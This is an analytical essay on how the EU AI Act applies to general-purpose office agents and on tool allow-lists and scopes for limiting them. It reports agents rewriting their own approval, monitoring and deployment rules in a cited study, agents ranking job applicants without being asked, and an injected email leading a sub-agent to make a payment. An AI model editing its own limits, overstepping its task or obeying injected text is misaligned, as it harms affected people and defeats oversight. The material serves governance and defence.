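| 4(a) | Recruitment or selection of natural persons | Ranking candidates for a recruiter | Helping a candidate adapt a CV to a vacancy |
| 5(a) | Deciding on essential public benefits or services, or who is eligible for them, by or for a public authority | Flagging sickness-benefit applications for investigation | Identifying which official should handle an application |
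| 5(b) | Creditworthiness or credit score of natural persons | Scoring a mortgage applicant on income and payment behaviour | Valuing the property offered as security |
| 5(c) | Risk assessment and pricing for natural persons in life and health insurance | Assessing a life insurance applicant's age, health and family history | Checking whether a health insurance claim is valid |

Matching a CV to a vacancy is high-risk when an employer uses the result to choose candidates. If a candidate uses it to choose vacancies, it falls outside the high-risk use case, even though the technical work can be almost the same.

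The treatment of fraud detection is even less intuitive. A system that checks loan applications for forged payslips is outside point 5(b) if fraud detection is its main intended use. One that flags suspicious benefit applications is high-risk under point 5(a), even though an official investigates each case, because the flag can delay or suspend payment. Point 5(c) has no fraud exception, so an insurer's risk-assessment system remains high-risk even if it also looks for fraud. An office agent asked to "check these documents for signs of forgery" could be doing any of these, and the documents might look much the same in each case.

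### Several agents with one purpose

A provider might try to avoid the high-risk class by building one agent to extract facts from CVs, a second to compare them with the job description and a third to sort the results. Each agent's work could look clerical on its own. In paragraph 75, the European Commission says that "split architectures are assessed as a whole". Several systems count as one if they have a combined purpose or joint outputs that materially influence a decision about an individual. This expressly includes agents that work through linked actions, as long as those actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose.

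Paragraph 76 keeps the exemption for procedural or preparatory functions that are genuinely separable and do not feed into outputs that materially influence the case. The exemption could still cover an agent that emails invitations after the manager has chosen the candidates, but not the agent that extracts the facts, because the ranking depends on those facts.

Paragraph 90 repeats the rule in looser language. It withdraws the exemption from a component of a complex system that materially influences a high-risk decision, and also from anything that belongs to "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems". Read literally, the second part would deny the exemption to a CV-filing function in any agent, whatever the agent is for. This is probably a drafting mistake, since paragraph 75 requires a high-risk purpose. Paragraph 90 also appears to cite the wrong paragraph, 72, which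 is about natural persons.

BSA objects that these paragraphs could impose high-risk duties on a company that develops a low-risk system if another company later builds it into a high-risk tool. BSA argues that the first company cannot control that decision and that Article 25 already makes the second company responsible. It also considers terms such as "genuinely separable" and "material influence" too vague, and warns that they could extend to an entire business process.

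The Commission justifies paragraph 75 as a way to prevent circumvention, which is a good reason when one provider designs the parts to work together. Without the rule, the provider of the three CV agents could claim an exemption for each one while applicants faced the same ranking. Preventing circumvention is a much weaker reason to reclassify a CV parser that an independent company sold for filing, because when that company classified its product, it could not have known about a ranking tool that somebody else built later.

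BSA's objection is therefore stronger against paragraph 90 than against paragraph 75. Paragraph 75 classifies the combined system and does not make every supplier its provider. Paragraph 90, however, removes the exemption from the component itself. The Commission could fix this by applying paragraph 90 only where the component's own provider intended it for the high-risk combination, which would still cover providers that deliberately split a high-risk system into components.

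BSA's concern about vague limits also applies to the wholesaler. Reconciling invoices shows which customers pay late, and the agent may use that history to judge the self-employed customer's credit. If it does, the bookkeeping contributes to a decision about a person. The bookkeeping is arguably still a separate task, because the wholesaler would need to reconcile its invoices even if it never gave credit. But the agent uses the same model for both tasks and may carry its notes from one to the other, so there is no obvious boundary for an assessor to examine.

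### The same architecture under different duties

The wholesaler's agent is an unusually compressed example of a pattern that runs through the whole market. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, divide agents into nine categories and point out that the vast majority share one architecture, a language model that calls tools. Their legal duties depend instead on the domain in which they work, the type of external action they take and the people whose rights they affect. Four of the nine categories are especially relevant to office work:

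| Category | Typical actions | Connected systems | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and accounting | Processing invoices, reconciling accounts | Accounting software, banking, email | High-risk if it assesses creditworthiness |
| Recruitment | Screening CVs, ranking candidates, scheduling interviews | Applicant database, calendar, email | High-risk |
| Customer service | Answering queries, processing refunds | Customer records, payments, email or chat | Transparency duties, but high-risk if part of credit or insurance decisions |
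| Personal assistant | Drafting replies, scheduling, summarising documents | Email, calendar, documents | Transparency duties |

All four can work through email, so an agent's access to a mailbox is very weak evidence of its legal class. The categories are also less precise than the Commission's draft, which came out six weeks later. Nannini and colleagues classify all recruitment as high-risk, but the draft would exempt an agent that only schedules interviews.

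The bigger difficulty is that the categories largely follow company departments, while a general agent works across them. The wholesaler's agent works in the first two rows within a few hours, and in the fourth if it also answers the manager's email. Nannini and colleagues advise providers to begin by listing everything the agent does in outside software, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. This list would show the move from invoices to CVs, because different people are affected. It would help less in separating filing CVs from choosing applicants, because in both tasks the agent reads the same CVs and writes to a file, and only the meaning of what it writes differs.

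### What deployed agents are used for

Most agent use in 2026 does not involve hiring, credit or benefits. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes a study by the AI company Anthropic of millions of interactions with its models. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls that agents made through Anthropic's public interface for developers. Back-office automation accounted for 9.1 percent, sales and customer management for 4.3 percent, and finance and accounting for 4.0 percent, according to the software company Cosmic.

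The supply of tools is similarly concentrated. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) examines 177,000 tools published for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside software, and finds that 67 percent are for software development and IT. Another 18 percent are for business management, finance and customer service, but the servers that offer those tools receive only about 5 percent of downloads, which suggests that developers have built far more business tools than companies have adopted.

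*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that software production also accounts for the largest share of tasks done with Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work. This is true for individual users, outside organisations and OpenAI's own staff. OpenAI's staff also use Codex for recruiting and sales, and recruiting, sales and marketing workers in outside organisations often use it to produce documents.

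None of these figures measures how much agent use falls within Annex III. "Finance and accounting" combines invoice matching, which is outside the annex, with credit assessment, which may be high-risk. Most of the work in these categories is probably routine, so the high-risk share should be lower than the totals. But the share of tool calls is a poor measure of how many people an agent affects, because an agent may make hundreds of calls to fix a software bug and only a few to reject 200 applicants.

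*How Organizations Use AI* (2026) studies ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of OpenAI's chatbot for large organisations, and counts both the users who perform a task and the messages they send. Many users perform financial, tax and legal tasks, but these tasks account for comparatively few messages. The data covers ordinary chat use. If agent use follows the same pattern, many companies may occasionally use an agent for a sensitive task without that task ever standing out in the statistics.

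The shares could also change quickly. The number of people using Codex each week grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, and Johnston and colleagues found the fastest growth outside software development. OpenAI's legal and recruiting staff produced almost none of their AI output with Codex in January, about 20 percent by early April, and roughly 75 percent within another month. OpenAI is not a typical employer, since its staff know the product well and have no usage limits. Its recruiters may also have used Codex mainly for emails and notes, so the increase shows how fast an agent can spread through a hiring department, but not how many applicants it ranked.

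## Who is responsible when the use changes, and who would notice?

Suppose the provider of the wholesaler's agent properly excluded recruitment and the other Annex III uses, so the agent was not high-risk when it went on sale. A month later, it is choosing people to interview. Nobody has assessed it for this use, and Article 25 of the AI Act governs who is responsible. The high-risk rules do not apply yet, but companies are already setting up agents those rules will cover.

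### How a customer becomes a provider

The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 25* gives three ways in which a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party takes on a provider's duties:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system.
- It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It modifies the intended purpose of a system that was not classified as high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

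Article 25(1)(c), the rule on changes of purpose, is the most important of the three for office agents. It expressly includes general-purpose AI systems and applies even if the customer doesn't change the software. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, treats the decision to use a general system in a high-risk area as the legal trigger.

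The rule applies only if the system was not already high-risk and the new use is high-risk under Article 6, taking its exemptions into account. Under paragraph 12 of the Commission's draft guidelines, an agent sold for any task is high-risk from the start, so a customer who uses it for recruitment has not changed its purpose, and the seller remains the provider. A company that sets up the agent to file CVs by vacancy does not become a provider, because the draft guidelines exempt that task.

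Article 25(1)(c) is also hard to reconcile with the definition of intended purpose. Article 3(12) defines the purpose by what the provider intends, so strictly speaking a customer cannot modify it. The sensible interpretation is that the customer replaces the provider's purpose with its own and becomes the provider whose intention defines the purpose. But the Act does not explain how deliberate or lasting the customer's decision has to be, which is the main difficulty with agents.

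### What the original provider still owes

Once a customer has taken over, the original provider is no longer the provider of "that specific AI system". It remains the provider of the same product for its other customers. Under Article 25(2), it must cooperate closely with the new provider and supply the information, technical access and other help that the new provider needs to comply. The 2026 amendment lists what this includes, where relevant:

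- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance with Article 16, which sets out a provider's duties
- information about known limitations and failure modes
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation

The original provider owes none of this if it has "clearly specified" that its system is "not to be changed into a high-risk AI system". The Official Journal text, in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), matches the Commission's version, including its clumsy wording. The exemption begins "This paragraph shall not apply", but the same paragraph also contains the sentence that ends the original provider's role. On a literal reading, a provider that forbade high-risk uses would remain responsible for a system that a customer had changed against its wishes. The rest of the exemption mentions only cooperation and documentation, so a court would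 probably limit it to those duties.

If the provider of a general agent states that recruitment is not a permitted use, the agent stays out of the high-risk class, and the provider does not have to help a customer who uses it for recruitment anyway. That customer then takes on all the duties of a provider but has no right under Article 25(2) to the information it needs. The wholesaler would have to document and test a system built on a model whose training data it has never seen.

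The release can also favour the wrong companies. A small firm that sells an agent only for reconciling invoices has little reason to mention recruitment. If a customer turns the agent into a recruitment tool, the firm has to cooperate because it never ruled out that change. A large company that sells a general agent with a careful list of excluded uses does not have to cooperate, although its agent was far more likely to be used for recruitment. If the small firm knows about the rule, it can avoid this duty by adding a sentence to its manual.

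CERRE identifies several gaps in the release. The Act does not specify where a provider must put the restriction, or whether it must back the restriction with technical safeguards. It is also unclear how the release relates to Article 25(4), which requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers of AI systems, models or tools to agree in writing on the information and help the provider needs. That article contains no release for suppliers that have forbidden high-risk use, so the wholesaler could argue that the agent's maker still owes it an agreement as a supplier. The maker would presumably reply that this reading would make the release pointless.

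### Three ways an agent can end up ranking applicants

A deliberate change is the easiest case. In CERRE's example, a company licenses a general-purpose system and builds a recruiting tool that sends it a job description and a batch of CVs with a prepared prompt, then returns a ranked shortlist with reasons for each candidate. CERRE concludes that the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The wholesaler would be in the same position if it connected the agent to its applications mailbox and saved a standing instruction to rank the candidates for every vacancy. It would be both provider and deployer, and would need to complete a conformity assessment before using the tool. A firm with a dozen employees could hardly manage that, so it should either leave the agent out of recruitment or buy a product that a vendor has already assessed for that use.

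Suppose the wholesaler bought the agent for bookkeeping and correspondence, and one employee pastes in 40 CVs and asks for the best five. CERRE discusses a similar case, in which a company gives all its staff a general assistant and some people in human resources use it to summarise CVs or compare candidates systematically. CERRE considers it unclear whether this use is connected closely enough to a high-risk purpose. The draft guidelines would probably exempt a factual summary but not a ranking. They do not settle whether a single request modifies the system's purpose.

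There is a good argument that a request outside the intended purpose does not change that purpose. Article 3(13) defines misuse as use outside the intended purpose, which implies that people can misuse a system without changing what it is for. If every such request modified the purpose, any high-risk misuse of a general agent would turn the customer into a provider. CERRE similarly warns that a low threshold for modification could turn many ordinary deployers into providers, such as a university whose staff use a general assistant to draft exam questions and sample answers.

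But a high threshold leaves the applicants without the Act's protection. If the employee's request is only misuse, there is legally no high-risk system, and nobody had to test whether the agent treats men and women alike. Data protection and discrimination law still apply. It would be reasonable to draw the line at whether the employer accepts the practice. An employer that learns its staff rank applicants with the agent and lets them continue has decided what the agent is for, unlike one that forbids the practice and could not have known about a single lapse. Article 25 permits this interpretation but does not require it. The Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights organisation, has asked the Commission to clarify when deployers become providers.

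In the hardest case, nobody asks for a ranking. The manager tells the agent to "get the bookkeeper vacancy sorted by Friday" and leaves for a trade fair. The agent finds 40 applications and three free interview slots, so it ranks the applicants to decide whom to interview. CERRE considers Article 25(1)(c) "not well-suited" to systems whose effective purpose emerges from their own behaviour. The rule requires a third party to modify the purpose, and the agent does not count as a party.

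If the manager's goal was to fill a vacancy with more applicants than interview slots, the manager arguably asked for the ranking without using the word, because meeting that goal involves choosing between people. The connection is much weaker if the instruction was to clear the week's backlog of email and the applications happened to be in it. What happens after the ranking also matters. A manager who returns, reads the shortlist and invites the people on it has at least adopted the result. If the agent has already sent the invitations, no person at the wholesaler has decided anything about the applicants. CERRE asks for guidance on how to divide responsibility between the provider of such an agent and the organisation in which it acts, but does not propose a division.

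### Does the agent's provider remain responsible?

One answer is that the duties fall on whoever sold the agent. Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2026), in *Boiling the Frog*, reach this conclusion for an employee who uses a general-purpose agent to prioritise or filter job applications. The paper shares four authors with Nannini and colleagues' study of agents under EU law. Its argument runs as follows:

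1. If the agent filters job applications, someone must be the provider of a high-risk system and someone must be its deployer.
2. The provider is whoever put the system on the market with an intended purpose that includes an Annex III use.
3. If a company markets a general-purpose agent, its purpose seems to include every use that its materials do not explicitly and consistently forbid.
4. The employee starts the high-risk use, but human involvement cannot change the purpose for which a system is intended.
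5. The provider's duties in Articles 9 to 17 therefore fall on the provider of the agent.

The argument is attractive when the agent acts on its own, because it does not depend on anyone at the customer changing anything. Its third step closely follows paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines. If the provider promised that the agent "does any office work" and excluded nothing, Bisconti and colleagues are right under the Commission's approach, whether the company, an employee or the agent itself began the ranking.

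The fourth step is weaker. The Commission's statement about human involvement comes from a passage on human review, where it prevents a provider from avoiding the high-risk class by having someone check the output. It does not establish that a customer can never give a system a new purpose. Article 25(1)(c) provides for that case, and binding legislation prevails over draft guidelines. The first step is also an assumption. When an employee misuses a properly limited agent, it is quite possible that nobody is the provider of a high-risk system.

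The opposite reading, which BSA defended in its July reply to the Commission, puts responsibility on the customer. This works when the customer is a company building a recruitment tool, because the company knows what it is building and can choose not to. It works much less well when an agent acts alone, because the provider designed the software that divides a goal into steps, and the manager who asked for a vacancy to be "sorted" has no influence over how it does so.

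Both readings are correct for some products, and which one applies depends on the provider's sales materials. The gap between them is the case where a provider has excluded recruitment in writing but its agent ranks applicants anyway, without a clear instruction to do so. An authority could argue that a product which regularly does this was never properly limited. But the definition of intended purpose does not count a system's behaviour as evidence, so the authority would need to find evidence in the provider's own materials, such as a demonstration in which the agent pursues open-ended goals across the whole office.

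### When the system itself changes

A provider that accepts high-risk status and has its agent assessed faces a different problem, because the agent may change afterwards. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also affect compliance with the high-risk requirements or modify the purpose for which the system was assessed. The modified system counts as new and needs a fresh assessment. If a customer made the change, the customer becomes the provider.

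CERRE tests the definition on a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer reconfigures it to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds the analysis of video recordings. Together these changes are likely to be a substantial modification. CERRE is less certain about smaller ones, such as these:

- using the system for all vacancies, not just entry-level jobs
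- retraining it on the last twelve months of applications
- changing the scoring weights through the vendor's own settings
- replacing the underlying model with a newer version, which the vendor does remotely

In each case, changes are compared with the initial assessment. If the provider describes a wide range of future changes in that assessment, fewer count as unforeseen. Article 43(4) makes this explicit for systems that continue to learn after sale, because changes that the provider determined in advance and documented are not substantial modifications. An agent outside the high-risk class has no such assessment to compare a change with.

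Agents can also change without an update. Many keep notes from one task to the next. Suppose a recruitment agent records that the manager usually rejects candidates who live far away, and begins to rank them lower. Nobody has altered the model or its instructions, but the agent now treats applicants differently from the version the provider tested. Nannini and colleagues call this runtime behavioural drift, and regard the boundary between expected adaptation and substantial modification as one of the main compliance problems for agents. They conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements.

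The definition of substantial modification makes this conclusion hard to avoid. To know whether an agent is still the system it assessed, a provider needs a description of the behaviour it expected and a record of what the agent has done. If the drift leaves no record, the provider cannot tell whether the agent has gone outside the assessed range, and an authority has no reason to accept the provider's assurance that it hasn't. The conclusion does not cover an agent whose memory the provider logs and can inspect. An agent that starts each task with no memory and a fixed model version should also drift much less.

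A change to one system can also affect another. CERRE describes a hospital in which one system scores the risk of surgery and another uses the score to decide how closely to watch patients afterwards. The first vendor updates its system within a plan it declared in advance, so the update is probably not a substantial modification. But the second system now receives scores that nobody tested it on, and its warnings may get worse even though no one has changed it. An office agent that relies on another company's agent could have the same problem.

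Bisconti and colleagues add the possibility that an agent rewrites its own limits. They ran 157 sequences of office tasks on nine models, each in an isolated workspace where the agent could list, read and write files. A sequence typically began with harmless edits, and a simulated user later made a risky request. Overall, 44.4 percent of the judged attempts ended with a file in an unsafe state. The rate exceeded 90 percent in the scenarios about loss of control, where agents often changed approval rules, monitoring rules or limits on deployment. They argue that when an agent edits the file containing its own operating limits, the change may count as a substantial modification. The agents were following bad instructions rather than deciding to escape their limits, and each model attempted each sequence only once. Even so, the results make it doubtful that a provider can keep an agent within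 its assessed purpose with a rule the agent can edit.

Harmonised standards are supposed to turn the Act's general requirements into technical specifications, and several drafts are relevant to these problems. According to Nannini and colleagues, the draft on risk management requires providers to consider a system's autonomy and adaptiveness in operation. Another draft covers logging, transparency and human oversight, and a third covers cybersecurity, including where to enforce an agent's privileges. The standards bodies were aiming to finish by the end of 2026, but these three were still unpublished in October. Nannini and colleagues also cite the Future Society, a policy organisation, which expects the standards to "likely fail to fully address risks from agents". Without a standard, providers still have to meet their duties under the Act, but they must work out how for themselves and are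 less certain that an authority will agree.

### Who would see the change?

Legal responsibility is of little use if nobody notices that the use has changed. The Act has four mechanisms that could reveal it, but three of them bind only once a system is classified as high-risk:

| Mechanism | Who operates it | What it could reveal | Does it bind outside the high-risk class? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic logs (Article 12) | Provider builds them in | Events that point to a risk or a substantial modification | No |
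| Deployer duties (Article 26) | Deployer | Use that departs from the instructions | No |
| Monitoring after sale (Article 72) | Provider | Changes in performance across customers | No |
| Market surveillance | AI Office and national authorities | Misclassified or non-compliant systems | Yes |

The rules for high-risk agents are fairly thorough. Article 12 requires the agent to be technically able to record relevant events automatically throughout its lifetime. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer must follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor how it operates. The deployer must also keep any logs it controls for at least six months, and tell the provider and the authority if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. An employer must inform affected workers and their representatives before using such a system at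 work. A deployer that uses a high-risk system to help make decisions about people must tell those people.

The European Commission's *Article 72* requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, some of which may come from deployers. The provider must also examine interactions with other AI systems where relevant, which could reveal the kind of knock-on effect that CERRE describes in the hospital. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan, three months before the duties begin for providers of Annex III systems.

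The wholesaler's agent, with its careful exclusions, falls outside these rules. Its provider doesn't have to build in logging, and the wholesaler doesn't have to keep logs or check how its staff use the agent. An applicant whom the agent ranked last has no right under Article 26 to be told that AI was involved. The duties that would reveal a change of use begin only after somebody has recognised it. Many companies will keep logs anyway for security, but a log of tool calls would show the agent opening 40 files and writing to a spreadsheet whether it was ranking applicants or reconciling invoices.

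The original provider is unlikely to find out from its customer. CERRE finds no direct duty in the Act for a customer to tell the original provider that it has modified the system. It adds that a company offering a general-purpose system to many customers through a programming interface may be unable to monitor all their uses. A customer that becomes a provider under Article 25 has to register its high-risk system in the EU database, but it would do so only if it realised that its status had changed, and the people most likely to change the use by accident are the least likely to know about that article.

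Market surveillance remains, and the 2026 amendment has divided it between the AI Office and national authorities. Under the European Commission's *Article 75*, the AI Office alone supervises an AI system if one company or corporate group developed both the system and its general-purpose model. Exceptions include critical infrastructure and some systems that banks provide. This exclusive power does not cover independent customers, so if the wholesaler uses an agent from a company that also makes the model, the AI Office supervises the seller and a national authority supervises the wholesaler. If the agent comes from a smaller firm that licenses its model from someone else, the national authority normally supervises both.

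A change of use can concern both national authorities and the AI Office. Suppose a national authority learns about the wholesaler's rankings and suspects the seller's exclusion was never genuine. It can ask the AI Office to investigate the seller, but it must set out the facts and its reasons, and the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will act. Article 75(2) separately requires national authorities to cooperate with the AI Office if deployers can use a general-purpose system directly for a high-risk purpose and the authorities have sufficient reason to think the system is non-compliant. Under that provision, a product's possible uses matter to its supervision, even though they do not determine its class.

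The bigger problem is that an authority needs a reason to investigate. It can read a provider's website and manual, and the Act has a procedure for systems that a provider has wrongly classified as not high-risk, but the authority cannot see what a customer's employee typed. Complaints would be the natural source of this information, but rejected applicants cannot complain about an agent ranking their CVs if they do not know that it did.

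The authorities also have limited capacity. The European Parliament and Council acknowledge in the 2026 amendment that member states were late to set up their governance and conformity assessment arrangements. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the Act fragments responsibility for agents and that the bodies enforcing it have few resources. Article 25 illustrates the fragmentation, because an authority may have to establish what the seller promised, what the customer configured and what the agent did on its own before it knows whom to investigate.

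### An inventory of what the agent does

A more practical starting point is the inventory that Nannini and colleagues recommend, which lists an agent's actions, data, connected systems and affected people. They regard it as the provider's foundational task, ahead of classifying the agent's architecture. The provider matches each entry to the laws it may trigger. A coding agent that releases software into a connected product may trigger the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. A sales agent that publishes posts on a platform may trigger the Digital Services Act, and in both cases the result does not depend on what the provider calls the agent.

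For the wholesaler's agent, one entry might record that it reads attachments in the accounts mailbox, writes to the payments spreadsheet and affects suppliers. If the agent later starts opening attachments in the applications mailbox, no entry covers that. A company can check this without interpreting the word "purpose". A deployer could keep such a list even if the agent is not high-risk and no law requires one.

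The inventory will reveal a change only if someone regularly compares it with logs of what the agent has done, and the Act does not require those logs for such agents. The inventory is also hard to complete for a general agent, because customers can connect new tools at any time. The provider can list the actions it has built in, but only the customer knows whether someone has since given the agent access to, for example, personnel files.

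## Can a fixed list of tools and permissions hold an agent to its purpose?

The inventory that Nannini and colleagues recommend only records what an agent does, but a company can turn it into a limit by giving the agent only the tools and data on the list. If the wholesaler's agent cannot open the applications mailbox, it cannot rank the people whose CVs are there, even if an employee asks it to. Such limits are standard in computer security and much older than AI agents.

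### Least privilege and permitted purposes

The principle of least privilege, from *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), is that every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". To apply it, whoever writes the rules has to know the job in advance, work out what access it needs and withhold everything else. This is tedious but possible for a payroll program, which does the same thing every month.

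However, a permission does not include the reason for the access. In their glossary, Saltzer and Schroeder define a permission as a particular form of access, such as reading rather than writing. A clerk with permission to read customers' addresses can use them to send invoices or advertisements.

Privacy policies, as Bertino, Li and Byun observe in *Purpose Based Access Control for Privacy Protection*, deal with which data serve which purposes, not with which users perform which actions. Byun, Bertino and Li (2005), in *Purpose Based Access Control of Complex Data for Privacy Protection*, propose a way to build those purposes into a database:

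1. Administrators arrange purposes in a tree, from general ones such as marketing to specific ones such as marketing by third parties.
2. They label data with allowed and prohibited purposes, which the paper calls "intended purposes".
3. They authorise job roles to use certain purposes, sometimes with conditions, such as only between 9 am and 5 pm.
4. A user states a purpose with each request. The system checks that the user's role covers it and then compares it with the label on the data.

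The system grants access only if the stated purpose is an allowed purpose or a more specific version of one. It refuses if the stated purpose is prohibited, or is a broader or more specific version of a prohibited purpose. For example, if a label prohibits third-party marketing, the system refuses a request for "marketing" in general, because that would include third-party marketing. Similarly, the Commission's draft guidelines treat a promise to do any office work as including the high-risk uses.

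This requires far more from the people writing the rules than least privilege does. They need a complete tree of purposes, labels for the data and authorisations for each role. They also have to trust the users, because the system checks whether a user is allowed to state a purpose, not whether the user really has it. An employee authorised for both billing and marketing can state "billing" and then use the addresses for a marketing mailing.

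This weakness is worse with an agent. If the model states the purpose of its own requests, the limit depends on information from the component it is supposed to restrict. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 89 sources, raises the same objection to any access rule that relies on facts the model supplies.

### How software enforces a fixed limit

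A tool allow-list avoids this problem because it does not ask for a purpose. It works in three steps:

1. The model proposes a call, which names a tool and gives its arguments, such as the recipient and text of an email.
2. Software outside the model compares the call with the list.
3. If the list permits the call, the software runs it. Otherwise the agent receives a refusal and has to try something else or stop.

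The model takes no part in the second step, so the list differs from a written instruction such as "use this agent only for invoices", which the model has to interpret and may not follow. Surapani and colleagues do not count instructions or safety training as enforcement, because both make compliance only probable. Training is still useful because it reduces the number of bad calls the outside software has to stop.

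In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026), Millstone, Akidau and colleagues measured what an outside check adds to written instructions. They work for Redpanda, a data company that uses a fuller version of the system they tested. The researchers gave agents tasks in simulated copies of Jira and ServiceNow, two products for tracking work requests. In the main comparison, protected data reached the agent or its answer, or a forbidden action took effect, in 57.6 percent of trials without the check and 0.2 percent with it.

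The tasks included deliberate attacks, so 57.6 percent is not a failure rate for ordinary office work. The check also filtered protected data out of the results, which a simple list of tools would not do. It reduced the share of tasks that agents completed from 79.1 to 60.9 percent, but the share they completed both usefully and safely rose by about 22 percentage points when the researchers weighted the results by groups of related tasks.

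An outside check works only if every call passes through it. Millstone and colleagues warn that hiding a tool from an agent is not enough if the tool still responds when called. The software also has to identify the agent without relying on information from the agent, since an agent with narrow permissions could otherwise obtain broader ones. The list also has to be kept where the agent cannot edit it. In tests by Bisconti and colleagues, agents often rewrote the files containing their approval rules.

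Software that checks requests close to the model can use the task and the earlier steps, but it is easier to bypass than software close to the data. Surapani and colleagues point out that software close to the data often receives only a valid credential. For example, a ledger receives the same request to read a customer's account whether the agent is matching a payment or assessing the customer for credit.

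### Permission tiers for coding agents

Companies rarely write a separate list for every agent. Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, proposes five standard tiers, each with its own list of permitted tools:

| Tier | Intended work | Changes to files | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Exploration and review | No | No |
| Scribe | Documentation and scanning | Only in declared folders | No |
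| Operations | Version control, automated builds and releases | Yes | Yes |
| Specialist | Coding and analysis | Yes | Yes |
| Orchestrator | Coordinating other agents | Yes | Yes |

Ordinary code enforces the tiers. If an agent's definition includes a tool outside its tier, the code blocks the agent's installation. For a scribe, it also works out the real location of each file the agent tries to change and rejects any location outside the declared folders. Madatha keeps language models out of this process, reasoning that one unpredictable component cannot reliably control another.

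After installation, enforcement of an agent's declared permissions depends on the product that runs it. Madatha found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rejects calls to tools outside the declared list, while Codex, Windsurf, OpenCode and Kiro did little or nothing to enforce the permissions in an agent's definition. Few developers seem to declare any. Among 6,145 agent configuration files in public GitHub repositories, fewer than 1 percent declared permissions, compared with 33 percent of the files for GitHub's automation service. The figure for agents is only a rough indication, because Madatha's detection software was fragile and found just 31 genuine cases.

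The permission tiers limit how much an agent can change, which is sensible for software development, where the main danger is damage to code. They are much less useful for keeping an agent to its intended purpose. A read-only agent with access to a folder of CVs could rank the applicants in its reply without changing any files.

### Access scopes in OAuth and the Model Context Protocol

Business software more often uses access scopes. OAuth is a widely used standard that lets a program use a person's account on another service without knowing the password. Once the person approves access, the program receives a token with scopes such as "files.read" or "email.send". The service checks the token each time the program makes a request.

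Surapani and colleagues point out that these scopes do not specify the task, the relevant documents, the permitted recipients or when the task ends. A newer extension called Rich Authorization Requests can include details of a single transaction, so it could limit a payment to one supplier and one amount. But somebody still has to translate the user's request into those details.

The Model Context Protocol has its own rules on scopes, but the current version of its *Authorization* (2026), dated 28 July 2026, makes authorization optional. Connections over the web that support authorization should follow the specification, while connections to a program on the same computer should not.

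An earlier revision of the Model Context Protocol (2025) added incremental consent, which lets an agent start with a few scopes and request more when it needs them. *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization*, from the software company WunderGraph, describes a server with separate scopes for reading and changing employee data, so an agent that only looks up employees never needs permission to edit their records. WunderGraph had assumed that requesting scopes step by step was a solved problem but found in practice that it was not.

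The Model Context Protocol's official guidance follows the principle of least privilege by recommending that agents request only the scopes they need. But if the server does not specify those scopes, the guidance is for the agent's software to request every scope the server lists. That list is meant to be minimal, so the limits on the agent's permissions depend on how carefully the server's developer wrote it.

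Permissions can also accumulate. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the protocol, software that requests additional scopes should keep the ones it requested earlier. This is practical for long tasks but poorly suited to an agent that changes tasks several times a day. If the wholesaler's agent gets access to personnel files in the morning to correct an address, it may still have access when somebody asks it to evaluate an employee in the afternoon. WorkOS, which sells login software, gives a more drastic example, in which an agent deletes a company's main database with a permission the user granted three hours earlier. The permission is still valid, and the protocol has no standard way for the server to require a person to confirm the deletion.

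### Five levels of privilege

Tiers and scopes mostly control which tools an agent can use. Surapani and colleagues argue that least privilege for agents has to apply at five levels:

- the tools that the agent can see
- whether the current step needs the tool that the agent has chosen
- the arguments of the call, such as the file, recipient or amount
- the data that the tool returns to the model, with sensitive fields removed where necessary
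- the access that the agent passes to a sub-agent, meaning another agent that does part of the work

A fixed list can set limits in advance at every level except the second, because whether a step needs a tool depends on the task. Some researchers therefore try to derive new permissions for each task.

Surapani and colleagues use an example to show why sub-agents' access matters. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes this request to a sub-agent for finance but omits the restriction that the task involves only reading. The sub-agent has a valid credential, so the payment goes through. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, in which an outsider induces a program to misuse authority it legitimately holds.

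### An allow-list for an agent that only handles invoices

Suppose the wholesaler decides to limit its agent to reconciling supplier invoices. A short allow-list might look like this:

| Tool | What the agent may do with it |
|---|---|
| Read email | Open messages and attachments in the accounts mailbox |
| Read ledger | Look up supplier accounts and purchase orders |
| Edit spreadsheet | Write to the monthly reconciliation sheet |
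| Send email | Write to the accounts manager only |
| Prepare payment | Draft payments of up to €5,000 to suppliers already on file, for a person to release |

The software blocks every other call, and a sub-agent can have no more access than the agent itself. The agent therefore cannot open the applicant database, the applications mailbox or the personnel files, and it cannot email an applicant. If a message the agent reads requests a payment to an unknown account, the payment tool blocks the payment. These limits hold however cleverly someone words a request, as long as every call passes through the check. An auditor can easily verify them by reading the list and trying a few forbidden calls.

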